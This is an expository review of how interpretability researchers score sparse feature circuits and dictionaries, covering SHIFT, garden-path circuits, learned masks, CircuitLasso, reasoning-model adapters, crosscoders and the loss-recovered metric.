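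Marks and colleagues also wanted to understand how the model chooses the verb, which requires inspecting every node. They therefore raised the threshold to get a circuit of manageable size for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. In Pythia-70M, this circuit had 86 nodes and a recovery ratio of 0.21. The circuit they inspected in Gemma-2-2B had 223 nodes and the same ratio. By this measure, the circuits behind their explanation leave out about four-fifths of the behaviour.

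That explanation has two pathways. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb forms. In the other, features that detect the start and end of a clause help carry the subject's number to the end of the relative clause, where the model predicts the verb. Gemma-2-2B has additional features that track the number of a noun phrase and stay active until the phrase ends. The Pythia-70M circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shares over 85 per cent of its features with this one, which suggests that the model handles the two constructions in much the same way.

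Two differences may explain why 86 nodes recover only 0.21 when fewer than 100 recover most of the behaviour. The higher figure summarises all four sentence types, while 0.21 is for one of them, perhaps a harder one. The 86 nodes also include features of the embedding, the model's first representation of each word, and the scoring excludes these features. Neither difference shows how much of the behaviour a reader of the diagram has understood.

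A score of 0.21 could arise in two ways. The missing nodes may be weaker versions of the ones in the diagram, such as additional detectors of plural nouns. The explanation would then be roughly right, and the score would be low only because the model spreads each function over many features. Or the missing nodes may do something else, and the diagram may show one of the less important ways the model arrives at the right verb. Someone would have to examine the missing nodes to find out which is the case.

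The features were easier to interpret than neurons. Marks and colleagues asked volunteers, mostly machine learning researchers, to rate how interpretable units were from 0 to 100. The average rating was 62 for the 30 features with the largest estimated effects on subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, 53 for random features, and 30 for the corresponding 30 neurons. These ratings cover only the most influential part of the circuit.

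Marks and colleagues also ran the method without a person choosing the behaviour. They grouped passages of ordinary text by the model's internal activity and computed a circuit for each of thousands of groups. One circuit continues numbered lists, and another predicts "to" after verbs such as "remember". Marks and colleagues describe evaluating these circuits as an open problem.

### Deleting features that a person judges irrelevant

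The recovery ratio doesn't depend on what the features mean, so shuffling all the descriptions in a circuit diagram would not change the circuit's score. Marks and colleagues therefore devised a test called Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), in which a person has to act on the descriptions.

They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They judged 55 of the 67 features in the classifier's circuit irrelevant and set them to zero. The test data contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table gives three accuracies in per cent. A classifier that ignores gender should score 50 on gender, the chance rate, and "worst group" is the lowest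 accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

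Worst-group accuracy rose from 24.4 to 76.0 per cent. The third row is the most informative comparison, because in it an automatic procedure picked the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, using balanced data that the person doing SHIFT never saw. Human judgement did as well as this procedure on overall accuracy and better on the worst group. Marks and colleagues could not run SHIFT with neurons because they could interpret hardly any.

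A later post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that this dataset is too easy. Ten of the 55 deleted features come directly after the embedding, where they can only respond to individual words. Deleting only those ten gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3 per cent, while deleting only the other 45 gave 58.5. A classifier trained without any SAE, on biographies with pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" removed, had a worst-group accuracy of 89.2 per cent, about the same as SHIFT with retraining.

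Deleting the ten word features produces most of the improvement, but deleting only the other 45 still produces about two-thirds of it. Presumably the later features get much of their information about gender from the early ones, so deleting either set interrupts the same flow of information. The stronger objection to SHIFT is that removing gendered words works equally well. In SHIFT's defence, someone who removes those words must already know that gender is the problem, whereas a person reading the 67 features could discover it. Still, the experiment mainly shows that people can recognise features for words like "she". The post does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method, and it calls for tests on concepts that can't be removed by deleting words.

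### Garden-path sentences

A garden-path sentence leads readers towards one structure and then turns out to have another. After "The guitarist knew the song", most people expect the sentence to end, but it could continue "was too long". *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) studied how models handle the beginnings of such sentences, using the SAEs of Marks and colleagues for Pythia-70M and public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

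They found circuits for two constructions, using 24 sentences for each. In the "guitarist" sentences, the possible continuations compared are a full stop and "was". In sentences like "After the politician signed the bill", they are a comma, which makes the bill the thing signed, and "was", which makes the bill the subject of a new clause. The recovery ratio uses the logit difference between the two continuations. Both models gave a higher probability to the comma in the "politician" sentences and to "was" in the "guitarist" sentences.

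Hanna and Mueller used the ratio from Marks and colleagues but computed it differently. They set features outside the circuit to zero rather than to their averages, and they calculated a ratio for each sentence and then averaged the ratios. They also scored the circuits on the same sentences they had used to find them. Even so, the circuits lacked some early-layer features, because a detector for a word that occurs in only one of the 24 sentences has a small average effect. They therefore included all the early-layer features in every circuit, which meant the embedding and layer 0 for Pythia-70M and layers 0 to 2 for Gemma-2-2B.

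The table compares their circuits with the two that Marks and colleagues read. People labelled the features in all six by hand.

| Model | Sentences | Size of circuit | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Agreement across a relative clause | 86 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Agreement across a relative clause | 223 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-70M | "Guitarist" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-70M | "Politician" | 65 | 3.48 |
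| Gemma-2-2B | "Guitarist" | 179 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "Politician" | 182 | 0.23 |

None of these scores is close to 1. Hanna and Mueller found that reaching a score near 1 takes many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and more than a thousand in Gemma-2-2B, which is too many to label by hand. They tried automatic labelling, but the labels tended to describe a passage's topic or words and miss its grammar. They acknowledge that they have not labelled the full mechanism.

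Hanna and Mueller explain the ratio of 3.48 by saying that the circuit lacks many features with a negative effect, which the previous section described as the cause of ratios above 1. Such features are part of the behaviour in these sentences, because some features support one reading and some the other, and the model's preference is the balance between them. When Hanna and Mueller lowered the threshold to include more features, the ratio moved slowly and unevenly towards 1.

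That is probably right, but averaging may also have contributed. A mean of 3.48 over 24 sentences could come from 23 sentences with a ratio of exactly 1 and a single sentence with a ratio of about 60.5. A ratio that large can occur when a sentence's all-on and all-off scores are nearly equal. The movement towards 1 would occur under either explanation, because every sentence's ratio is exactly 1 once all the features are included. The 24 separate ratios would show which explanation matters more.

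Besides computing the ratio, Hanna and Mueller changed the strengths of features that detect subjects, objects and the ends of clauses, to push the model towards the reading it had not preferred. In the "politician" sentences, they raised the subject detectors and switched off the object detectors at "bill", and moved the end of the clause to "signed". Pythia-70M then preferred "was" to the comma. The opposite change reversed its preference in the "guitarist" sentences. Changing the same number of random features had almost no effect. The results held on about 15,900 further sentences.

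A circuit with a recovery ratio of 0.20 contained features whose labels correctly predicted the effect of changing them. A low ratio therefore doesn't mean that the features are unimportant or that people have misread them. But large changes can also damage the model's predictions. When Hanna and Mueller raised strengths to 100 in Gemma-2-2B, the full stop became more likely than "was" in the "guitarist" sentences, but its probability was only 0.004. They think other words had probably become more likely than either, which a logit difference between two words would not show.

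### Learned masks on a larger model

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from the MATS research programme, claims to find small circuits with high scores. It places SAEs at only four points in the residual stream, about ten layers apart, and leaves out the error terms. It selects features with a mask trained to match the full model's logit difference, and sets the remaining features to their averages at each position.

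The tasks were agreement across a relative clause, name completion, and predicting the output of short Python programs, some of which contain an error. One of the circuits reached 95 per cent with fewer than 20 features. On every task, masks recovered more than integrated gradients did, and with fewer features. The gap was small for agreement but large for looking up a name in a Python dictionary, where circuits from integrated gradients did not exceed 50 per cent.

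The percentage is the circuit's performance divided by the model's, without subtracting the all-off score. This should make little difference for agreement. With every feature set to its average, the later layers get the same input for every sentence, so the model favours the same verb form by the same amount c each time. This counts as +c when that form is right and −c when it is wrong, so the all-off score averages 0 if there are equally many singular and plural subjects.

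Leaving out the error terms makes the 95 per cent more impressive than a similar score with them included, because no unlabelled vector can contribute to the answer. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* also points out that counting error terms as nodes creates a perverse incentive. A worse SAE leaves more of the activation in its error term, so a circuit that includes this term needs fewer nodes for the same score and is rated as better.

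However, the circuit sizes are hard to compare with those in the earlier studies. Marks and colleagues put three SAEs in every layer, while the mask circuits use four in the whole model, with the original layers running unchanged between them. Such a circuit shows which information has to pass through the four SAEs, but not where or how the model computes it, a limitation that the interim report acknowledges. The design also adds nodes on some tasks. In name completion, a name has to pass through every SAE even if no layer in between uses it, so the circuits include many features for individual names.

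Because the mask is trained to match the logit difference, it might also select features that can produce the right answer but that the model doesn't normally use. To check this, the MATS team ran the completeness test of Wang and colleagues on the team's own 55-node agreement circuit, removing five random subsets of 14 nodes in turn from both the circuit and the full model. The two mostly behaved alike. Removing all 55 nodes left the model at chance. These results are stronger evidence than complement recovery alone, although five random subsets could easily miss a backup that appears only when particular features are off together. When masks were trained to different sizes, the features in the smaller circuits were almost always present in the larger ones.

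The most convincing evidence is that the circuit led to a correct prediction of a mistake by the full model. In the Python task, the program looks up a name in a dictionary of ages, and Python reports an error if the name is not one of the dictionary's keys. The circuit relied on features that detect any repeated word, which suggested that the model would go wrong if the name was in the dictionary as a value instead of a key. In the example given, the full model assigned 66 per cent probability to "1", the start of an age, and 8 per cent to the error message that Python would print. This is only one example, but the prompt was unlike the ones used to train the mask.

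### Finding circuits without ablation

Gradient methods and learned masks both need backward passes through the model, which becomes expensive with large dictionaries. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose CircuitLasso, which only needs recordings of the features' strengths on many inputs. If Z₁ holds the strengths at one point in the model and Z₂ those at a later point, the method looks for a table of numbers A that makes

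‖Z₂ − AᵀZ₁‖² + λ‖A‖₁

as small as possible. The first part measures how badly the earlier features predict the later ones. The second part is the sum of the sizes of all the numbers in A, multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes most of them to exactly zero. Each number that remains is a connection in the circuit. A similar regression connects the features to the model's final prediction.

The regression finds features that predict each other, whether or not one affects the other. If two early features are nearly always active together and only one of them influences a later feature, the regression may pick the wrong one. Yin and colleagues accept this limitation and describe the result as an approximate map of the strongest dependencies, not a measurement of causal effects.

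Yin and colleagues mainly test CircuitLasso by counting the differences between the connections it finds and those in circuits whose structure is known, so this test doesn't use a recovery ratio either. On 16 synthetic cases and on name completion, CircuitLasso was about as accurate as attribution patching with integrated gradients and much faster, but this comparison used the model's ordinary components. For SAE features, they present a qualitative case study on judging whether sentences are grammatical, and a practical task in which the circuits helped a classifier work on new kinds of data. They note that masks maximise recovery directly and so offer guarantees that CircuitLasso lacks, and they leave comparing the two methods to future work. The accurate match on known circuits is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a group of features found this way would reproduce the behaviour with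 everything else turned off.

### What a sufficient group leaves open

A score close to 1 in one of these tests means that, with the other features held at their averages (mean ablation), the feature circuit is sufficient to move the model's choice between two words about as far as the whole model does. Mean ablation preserves the model's tendency to predict a verb, so an agreement circuit that scores 1 may explain why the model predicts "are" instead of "is", but not why it predicts a verb at all.

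The test also doesn't check the arrows in a circuit diagram. Marks and colleagues estimate the strength of each connection and draw the strong ones, but when they score a circuit they leave all its nodes on and let them interact freely. Two diagrams with the same nodes would get the same score, even if one showed the noun detectors feeding the verb features directly and the other showed the information passing through the clause detectors. Hanna and Mueller also didn't test their connections. If two features feed a third, their circuits don't show whether the third needs both or only one.

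Finally, a circuit that explains one prediction may not explain the model's behaviour on other tasks that seem to need the same ability. Hanna and Mueller asked Gemma-2-2B yes-or-no questions about complete garden-path sentences, such as whether the boy fed the chicken in "The boy fed the chicken smiled". The model answered 83 per cent of the questions correctly for the "guitarist" construction and 71 per cent for the "politician" one. If it answered from its reading of the sentence, it should have reused the next-word circuit's features for subjects, objects and clauses. But the circuits for the answers shared none of their features with the next-word circuit for the "guitarist" construction and only 0.2 per cent for the "politician" one, and many of their strongest features simply promoted "Yes" or "No".

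## Feature groups tested on long generated answers

Hu and colleagues tested feature groups on whole answers to maths and science questions. Choosing a verb takes one prediction, but a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it answers, and each becomes part of the input for the next. Switching off a feature therefore changes both the next word and the text the model later works from.

### A model inside a model

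The reasoning model in their study is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its developers took an open maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and trained it on 800,000 samples from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, a procedure known as distillation. This changed weights throughout the network, but transcoder adapters imitate only the change in the MLPs. In each of the 28 layers, the base model's MLP runs next to a transcoder with 8,192 features, and the two outputs are added:

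base MLP output + adapter output ≈ reasoning model's MLP output

Attention and embeddings come from the reasoning model. Without the adapter, the model is a *hybrid* of the reasoning model's attention and the base model's MLPs. This hybrid is the all-off baseline. The all-on baseline is the model with the full adapter, which still only approximates the reasoning model. The last column of the table shows how often each model's most likely next token differs from the reasoning model's.

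| Model | Attention and embeddings | MLPs | Different next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | base | base | 39.2% |
| Hybrid (all off) | reasoning | base | 28.5% |
| Full adapter (all on) | reasoning | base + adapter | 9.2% to 13.6% |
| Reasoning model | reasoning | reasoning | 0% |

The five adapters, which differ in sparsity, recover between (28.5 − 13.6) / 28.5 = 0.52 and (28.5 − 9.2) / 28.5 = 0.68 of the difference between the hybrid and the reasoning model. Hu and colleagues recovered only 0.70 when they retrained the hybrid's MLPs directly, without sparse features, so most of the densest adapter's shortfall has little to do with sparsity. They attribute it to the training data, since the adapters learned from answers written by a different reasoning model, QwQ-32B.

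On four benchmarks, the adapters produced answers about as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50 to 90 per cent of its accuracy gain over the base model. A group of features that matched the full adapter's accuracy could therefore still miss up to half of that gain. Because the answer lengths are similar, it makes little difference to a length score whether 1 represents the full adapter or the reasoning model.

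Recovering accuracy is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because an adapter might bring out abilities that the base model already has without copying what training did. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 adapter on a 32-billion-parameter model. Such an adapter is about the smallest possible change to a weight matrix, yet it recovered 73 to 90 per cent of the reasoning-benchmark performance that full retraining gives. The internal checks matter more. When Hu and colleagues put adapters into only some of the reasoning model's layers, its predictions always changed less than when they replaced all the layers. This suggests that each adapter imitates its own layer and doesn't depend on later adapters to undo its errors.

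### Tracing "wait" to two kinds of feature

Reasoning models often write "Wait" partway through an answer and then reconsider. Hu and colleagues studied one such interruption in a model's answer to a competition problem about number bases. After about 1,100 tokens, the model had correctly worked out that the bases were 21 and 49, which sum to 70, but its most likely next token was "Wait".

They drew an attribution graph for this prediction, a diagram that estimates how much each feature influences the others and the next token. The largest contributions came from features that directly promote hesitation words. These *hesitation output features* received little input from other adapter features, apart from what Hu and colleagues call *template features*, which are active only on the prompt's formatting tokens, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. The rest of the influence came from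 the text itself, including earlier occurrences of "wait", through the base model's MLPs.

The graph showed no meaningful influence from the proposed answer, 70, and no features for checking a result or expressing doubt. Graphs for other occurrences of "wait" looked similar, including one where a typo in the prompt seemed to confuse the model. So "wait" may not indicate that this model has noticed a mistake.

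A handful of graphs can only suggest this, so they wrote the two selection rules described earlier, which together select about one in forty of the adapter's features. They ran the tests on an adapter that averages 1.4 active features per token in each layer, or about 39 across the whole network.

### Adding the groups to the hybrid

Hu and colleagues tested whether the groups are sufficient by switching off all the other features in the adapter and counting how often "wait" appeared in the answers. The recovery ratios below take the hybrid's rate as exactly 0.

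| Adapter features on | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|
| none (hybrid) | near 0 | 0 |
| 811 template features | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 4,812 output features | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| both groups | 8.2 | 1.49 |
| all 229,000 | 5.5 | 1 |

If the two groups had worked independently, together they would have produced about 1.7 "waits" per 1,000 tokens and a ratio of 0.31. Most of the effect requires both groups, so this is a real example close to the "needs both" case in the earlier table of two features. A researcher who tested only the template features would have had good reason to discard them.

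Template features are active before the answer begins, and attention can carry their output to every later position. The graph suggests that they strengthen the output features at those positions, which also respond to the text written so far. On this reading, the template features supply a constant signal that the model is writing a reasoned answer, and the output features turn that signal into "wait" at particular points. The experiment confirms that the groups interact, but not that they interact in this way.

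Because of the interaction, the template features have no single share of the behaviour. Adding them to the hybrid raises the rate by 0.2 (0.04 on the scale), while adding them after the output features raises it by 6.7 (1.22). Removing them from the full adapter after the output features have been removed lowers the rate by 1.0 (0.18). All three are correct measures of what the template features contribute, though the largest is about 30 times the smallest.

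The ratio of 1.49 is another score above 1 from an incomplete group. With only the two groups on, the model writes "wait" about once every 120 tokens, compared with once every 180 for the full adapter. Hu and colleagues then added about 5,000 more features, chosen because they are active just before words of hesitation, and the rate fell to the full adapter's level. They suggest that these features make the model's continuations more varied. Next-token probabilities must add up to 1, so a feature that promotes another continuation makes "wait" less likely even if it has nothing to do with hesitation.

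The extra features did not change the length of the answers, so a test that measured only length would not have shown that the smaller group lacked them.

### Removing the groups from the adapter

The opposite test keeps everything in the adapter on except the chosen features. Removing the output features reduced the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 1.5, and removing the template features as well reduced it to 0.5. The same removal shortened the answers and lowered accuracy on one benchmark, AIME25, which consists of the 30 problems from a 2025 American maths competition.

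| Behaviour | Full adapter | Both groups removed | Hybrid | Complement recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | 5.5 | 0.5 | near 0 | 0.09 |
| Answer length in tokens | 7,800 | 3,500 | 1,200 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy on AIME25 | 26% | 20% | 5% | 0.71 |

For length, for example, the share of the adapter's effect that remains is (3,500 − 1,200) / (7,800 − 1,200) = 0.35. Removing these 5,623 features eliminates 91 per cent of the adapter's effect on "wait", 65 per cent of its effect on length and 29 per cent of its effect on AIME25 accuracy. On the other three benchmarks (MATH500, AMC23 and GPQA Diamond), accuracy did not change, although the answers were less than half as long. The group explains nearly all of the model's habit of writing "wait", but does not fully explain its reasoning.

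The drop on AIME25 is 18 fewer correct answers out of 300, with ten attempts at each problem. Chance could plausibly produce a difference of that size. But AIME25 also has the longest answers, at around 13,000 tokens, and second thoughts might be most useful there, so I would not conclude that reducing hesitation leaves accuracy unharmed.

The zero point of the length scale, and therefore the figure of 0.35, depends on how repetitive text is counted. The hybrid often gets stuck repeating a phrase, so Hu and colleagues measure an answer's length only up to where the repetition starts. This is sensible, because repetition isn't reasoning. The rule shortened 32 per cent of the hybrid's answers and 8 per cent of the adapter's. If those answers had run to the limit of 32,768 tokens, the hybrid would have averaged more than 10,000 tokens and would no longer have counted as a model that gives short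 answers.

It is less clear why accuracy holds up when the hesitation features are removed. One possible reason is that hesitation is a small part of what the adapter learned. Hu and colleagues had a language model sort 7,000 of the features by the texts that activate them. It classed 48 per cent as general language, 37 per cent as technical content in maths, science or code, and only 8.6 per cent as specific to reasoning models. Removing the hesitation features leaves most of the technical features active.

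Distilled models may be unusual in this respect. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* describes an attempt to rebuild reasoning models from their base models by adding a direction for each reasoning behaviour. A classifier decided when to add each one. This recovered about 76 per cent of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, but only 11 per cent for distilled models. Distillation seems to teach much more than when to reason, so the split between hesitation and accuracy might look different in a model trained by reinforcement learning.

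### Random features and circular selection

As a control, Hu and colleagues added and removed random features. Even 50,000 random features had a smaller effect than the 5,623 chosen ones, a group nearly nine times smaller. If they drew the 50,000 from the whole adapter, about 1,200 would have been hesitation or template features, which makes the control stricter. The control also addresses a possible flaw in the sufficiency test. Each adapter adds a constant bias vector, which presumably stays on when the features are zeroed, whereas the hybrid has no such vector. A random group would benefit from the bias just as much as the chosen one.

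However, comparison with a random group doesn't remove the circularity in the experiment. The output features are selected because they promote "wait" or similar words, and the test then counts occurrences of "wait". Hu and colleagues concede that it is "perhaps unsurprising" that these features are necessary.

This objection doesn't apply to some of the results. The template features were selected by where they are active, not by the words they promote, yet they raise the rate from 1.5 to 8.2 when the output features are on. The rule also didn't guarantee that the output features would be sufficient, and on their own they mostly weren't.

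The answers may be shorter simply because the words are missing, in which case their length isn't independent evidence. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) prevented models from writing words such as "wait". Their method, NoWait, needs no knowledge of the model's internals, and it shortened the reasoning of five series of models by up to 27 to 51 per cent without making the models less useful. Removing the hesitation features shortened answers by 55 per cent. The models and tests differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but any intervention that stops a model from writing "wait" can be expected to shorten its answers. Banning the same words in the full adapter would show how much of the 55 per cent is due to the words alone.

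### Does the result hold for the reasoning model?

All of these scores describe the model with adapters. Deleting a feature has the same effect as adding a copy of it with its output reversed, so Hu and colleagues tested the reasoning model itself by adding an adapter built from reversed copies of the hesitation and template features. At full strength, this adapter made the text incoherent. At half strength, it shortened the answers and reduced accuracy slightly, though by somewhat more than in the model with adapters.

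The failure at full strength shows that the adapters don't match the reasoning model's MLPs exactly. If they did, subtracting the features from the reasoning model would give the same result as deleting them from the adapter, where the text stayed coherent. Hu and colleagues suspect that the features receive somewhat different inputs in the reasoning model. The half-strength result still shows that these directions affect the length of the original model's answers. It doesn't test whether the features are sufficient, because the reasoning model's MLPs contain everything that training changed, and the chosen part can't be left on by itself.

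### Chat-specific features in a crosscoder

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question without selecting features by the words they promote. They compared the base version of Gemma-2-2B with its chat-tuned version using a *crosscoder*, a sparse dictionary trained on both models' activations at once. Each feature has one strength shared by both models and a separate direction for reconstructing each model's activation. If a feature's direction for the base model is almost zero in length, the feature appears to be specific to the chat model.

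A feature can appear chat-only when it isn't. A training penalty on the length of the directions can shrink a feature's base direction to zero even though the base model uses the feature, or the dictionary may rebuild the same content in the base model from other features. Minder and colleagues found that most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only features in a crosscoder with this penalty had one of these problems. A crosscoder that directly limits the number of active features, without penalising length, mostly avoided both problems.

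They then tested whether the features that looked most chat-specific make the base model behave like the chat model. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the chat directions of a group of features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. The score was the KL divergence from the real chat model's predictions, on 512 conversations. It converts to a recovery ratio:

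R = 1 − KL with the group added / KL with nothing added

Here 1 is the original chat model, and 0 is the chat model's later layers running on the base model's activation. For tokens 2 to 10 of the answers, the second kind of crosscoder gave these results:

| Features added | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|
| more chat-specific half of 3,176 features | 0.50 |
| less chat-specific half | 0.06 |
| whole dictionary | 0.78 |

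The two halves contain the same number of features, so the gap between 0.50 and 0.06 supports the ranking. The dictionary can recover at most 0.78, and the better half recovers 0.50 / 0.78 = 0.64 of that. In the crosscoder with the length penalty, ranking features by the same measure did not identify the ones that mattered.

Over whole answers, the full dictionary recovered only 0.59. Swapping in the chat model's error term, the part the features don't capture, while leaving the base model's features unchanged recovered slightly more. The error term therefore contains at least as much of the difference between the models as the features do, although it recovered much less than they did on the early tokens.

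The two ratios for whole answers add up to more than 1, but this needn't mean that the features and the error term duplicate each other. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits, so closing half of a gap removes about three-quarters of the divergence. If the features and the error term each closed a different half of the gap, each would score about 0.75, and the ratios would add up to about 1.5. For the same reason, a ratio of 0.50 based on KL divergence is not equivalent to recovering half of a logit difference.

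Minder and colleagues compared predictions at each position in answers the chat model had already written, so a bad prediction could not change the text that followed and cause further errors. Divergence was more than three times as high on the early tokens as across the whole answers, probably because a few words of a chat-style answer already indicate how it should continue.

Formatting tokens also mattered here. About 40 per cent of the chat-only features were active mainly on them. Minder and colleagues tried using the chat model's full activation at those few positions in the prompt and the base model's everywhere else. The resulting predictions were as close to the chat model's as those obtained by adding the better half of the features (1,588 of them) throughout the conversation, or slightly closer.

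## Replacing activations with the whole feature dictionary

Minder and colleagues scored their whole dictionary as well as groups of its features, so readers can tell how much of a group's shortfall comes from the dictionary. Most tests of whole dictionaries use ordinary text rather than a particular behaviour. They measure how well a model still predicts that text when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activation.

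### Loss recovered

The usual score uses next-word prediction loss, with the reconstruction spliced in at one point and no error term. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

loss recovered = 1 − (L(rebuilt) − L(original)) / (L(zeros) − L(original))

L(zeros) is the loss when the later layers receive zeros in place of the activation. The metric is the same recovery ratio as before, with the loss as the score. A perfect dictionary gets 1, and a dictionary that always outputs zeros gets 0.

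The weak point is L(zeros). Training never exposes the later layers to a residual stream of zeros, so their predictions from one can be worse than blind guessing. (A model that gives 50,000 tokens equal probability has a loss of 10.8.) Suppose the original loss is 3, zeros raise it to 13, and the average activation raises it to 7. Three dictionaries would then score as follows:

| Loss with the dictionary | Typical probability of the right token, relative to the original | Score with zeros as baseline | Score with the average as baseline |
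|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 90% | 0.99 | 0.975 |
| 3.5 | 61% | 0.95 | 0.875 |
| 4.5 | 22% | 0.85 | 0.625 |

With the last dictionary, the model gives the right token less than a quarter of its original probability, yet the dictionary still scores 0.85. With a distant baseline, nearly every dictionary scores close to 1, and large differences in damage appear in the second or third decimal place.

Real dictionaries show the same pattern. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate SAE for each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. At the last layer, the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.389, which cuts the typical probability of the right token by about a third, but it still scored 0.945. The baseline can also reverse a ranking. The SAE at layer 1 raised the loss by 0.099 and scored 0.987, while the one at layer 2 raised it by only 0.075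 but scored 0.983. This happens because replacing activations with zeros does more harm at layer 1, so the same increase in loss lowers the score less there.

By contrast, replacing a single MLP's output with zeros may hardly raise the loss. As with any recovery ratio, the score is very sensitive to small differences when the two baselines are this close.

Loss recovered is an average over ordinary text, so even with a good baseline it can miss the behaviour under study. Suppose a behaviour affects one token in a thousand, and the dictionary raises the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss then rises by 0.005, and if the baseline losses differ by 10, the score drops by 0.0005. Because the behaviour can disappear even when loss recovered is 0.99, a researcher who wants to explain it has to run the prompts that elicit it with all the features on.

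### The 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4

The best-known example of this problem is a 16-million-feature SAE that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained on GPT-4's residual stream, about five-sixths of the way through the model (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). Its loss recovered was 98.2 per cent. They put this figure in a footnote because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that a dictionary can explain the behaviour very poorly and still score well.

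The main text of "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" compares GPT-4, running on the SAE's reconstructed activations, with weaker language models. With the SAE in place, GPT-4's loss was about what one would expect from a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power.

Both figures describe the same loss, but the first makes it sound better than it is and the second probably makes it sound worse. Loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose the part of the loss that training can still remove is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, an exponent chosen for illustration. A model trained with a tenth of the compute then has only 12 per cent more of this removable loss. But developers pay for the other nine-tenths because small improvements in loss can bring noticeably better abilities, and the comparison expresses the damage in terms of that compute.

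It has drawbacks too. It requires a family of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, which few researchers outside the large companies have. The rebuilt GPT-4 may also differ from the smaller model with the same loss, perhaps keeping some advanced abilities and losing some simple ones. And the 10 per cent figure is for one SAE at one layer, whereas many circuits span several layers.

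### Mean baselines, loss differences and KL divergence

One simple repair is to use the average activation as the baseline instead of zeros, which spreads the scores out, as the last column of the table shows. Gao and colleagues already use this baseline for a related measure, reconstruction error. They divide a dictionary's squared error by the squared error from always guessing the average activation, which gives the share of the variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained. This measure doesn't depend on the later layers, so it treats errors of the same size alike, whether or not they change the prediction.

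Reporting the plain loss difference avoids choosing a baseline. Readers can convert it into a change in probability, as above, and it doesn't depend on how badly the model handles zeros. However, two models can have the same loss and predict different things. Suppose the original model divides its probability equally between the right word and one wrong word. The rebuilt model also gives the right word 50 per cent, but gives that wrong word only 1 per cent and another wrong word 49 per cent. The loss is the same, but the KL divergence between the two models is about 2. KL divergence is therefore the better measure for explaining what a model does, including its mistakes. Gao and colleagues used both measures and found that each followed a power law in the reconstruction error as the dictionaries grew at a fixed sparsity.

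These measures quantify only how much a dictionary preserves. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of whether that is enough. It scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, including loss recovered. Researchers usually plot loss recovered against the number of active features, because more active features make reconstruction easier, and treat a better curve as progress. Karvonen and colleagues call this curve "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs.

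Accurate reconstruction can't be sufficient, because a dictionary with unlimited features could assign one to each possible activation and reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active feature. Such a dictionary would be a lookup table that explains nothing about the model.

The benchmark also includes a realistic case, the Matryoshka SAE. These SAEs learn to reconstruct activations from nested parts of the dictionary as well as from the whole, so the smaller parts have to hold the more general features. They had slightly worse fidelity than other designs but did best on five of the eight measures. One of these tests whether a single feature can identify a named concept. Another, adapted from SHIFT, tests whether deleting a few features removes an unwanted correlation from a classifier. Choosing the dictionary with the highest loss recovered would therefore often give worse features.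 This only compares SAEs with each other, though, and on several of the benchmark's tasks, methods without SAEs did better than any of them.

### A dictionary that scores above 1

Loss recovered can exceed 1, because a model can predict text better from a reconstruction than from the original activation. This happens with ScopeSAE, and Zeng and colleagues know of no earlier report of it. For each token, their method estimates which layer's activation, from layers 3 to 11, matters most for predicting the next token. It trains a single SAE on the chosen activations and puts each reconstruction back at the layer its activation came from. With 64 active features, the loss fell by 0.20 and loss recovered was 1.03. An ordinary SAE at layer 11 with the same number of active features raised the loss by 0.10.

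The method uses the true next token to choose the layer, which might give it an unfair advantage. Zeng and colleagues therefore retrained it using the model's own top prediction instead, and the loss fell by 0.21. When they applied the same selection rule to SAEs trained separately on each layer, the loss rose by 0.08. So neither access to the true token nor the choice of layer is enough to explain the effect. Unlike an ordinary SAE, the method requires running the model to the end before choosing where to intervene.

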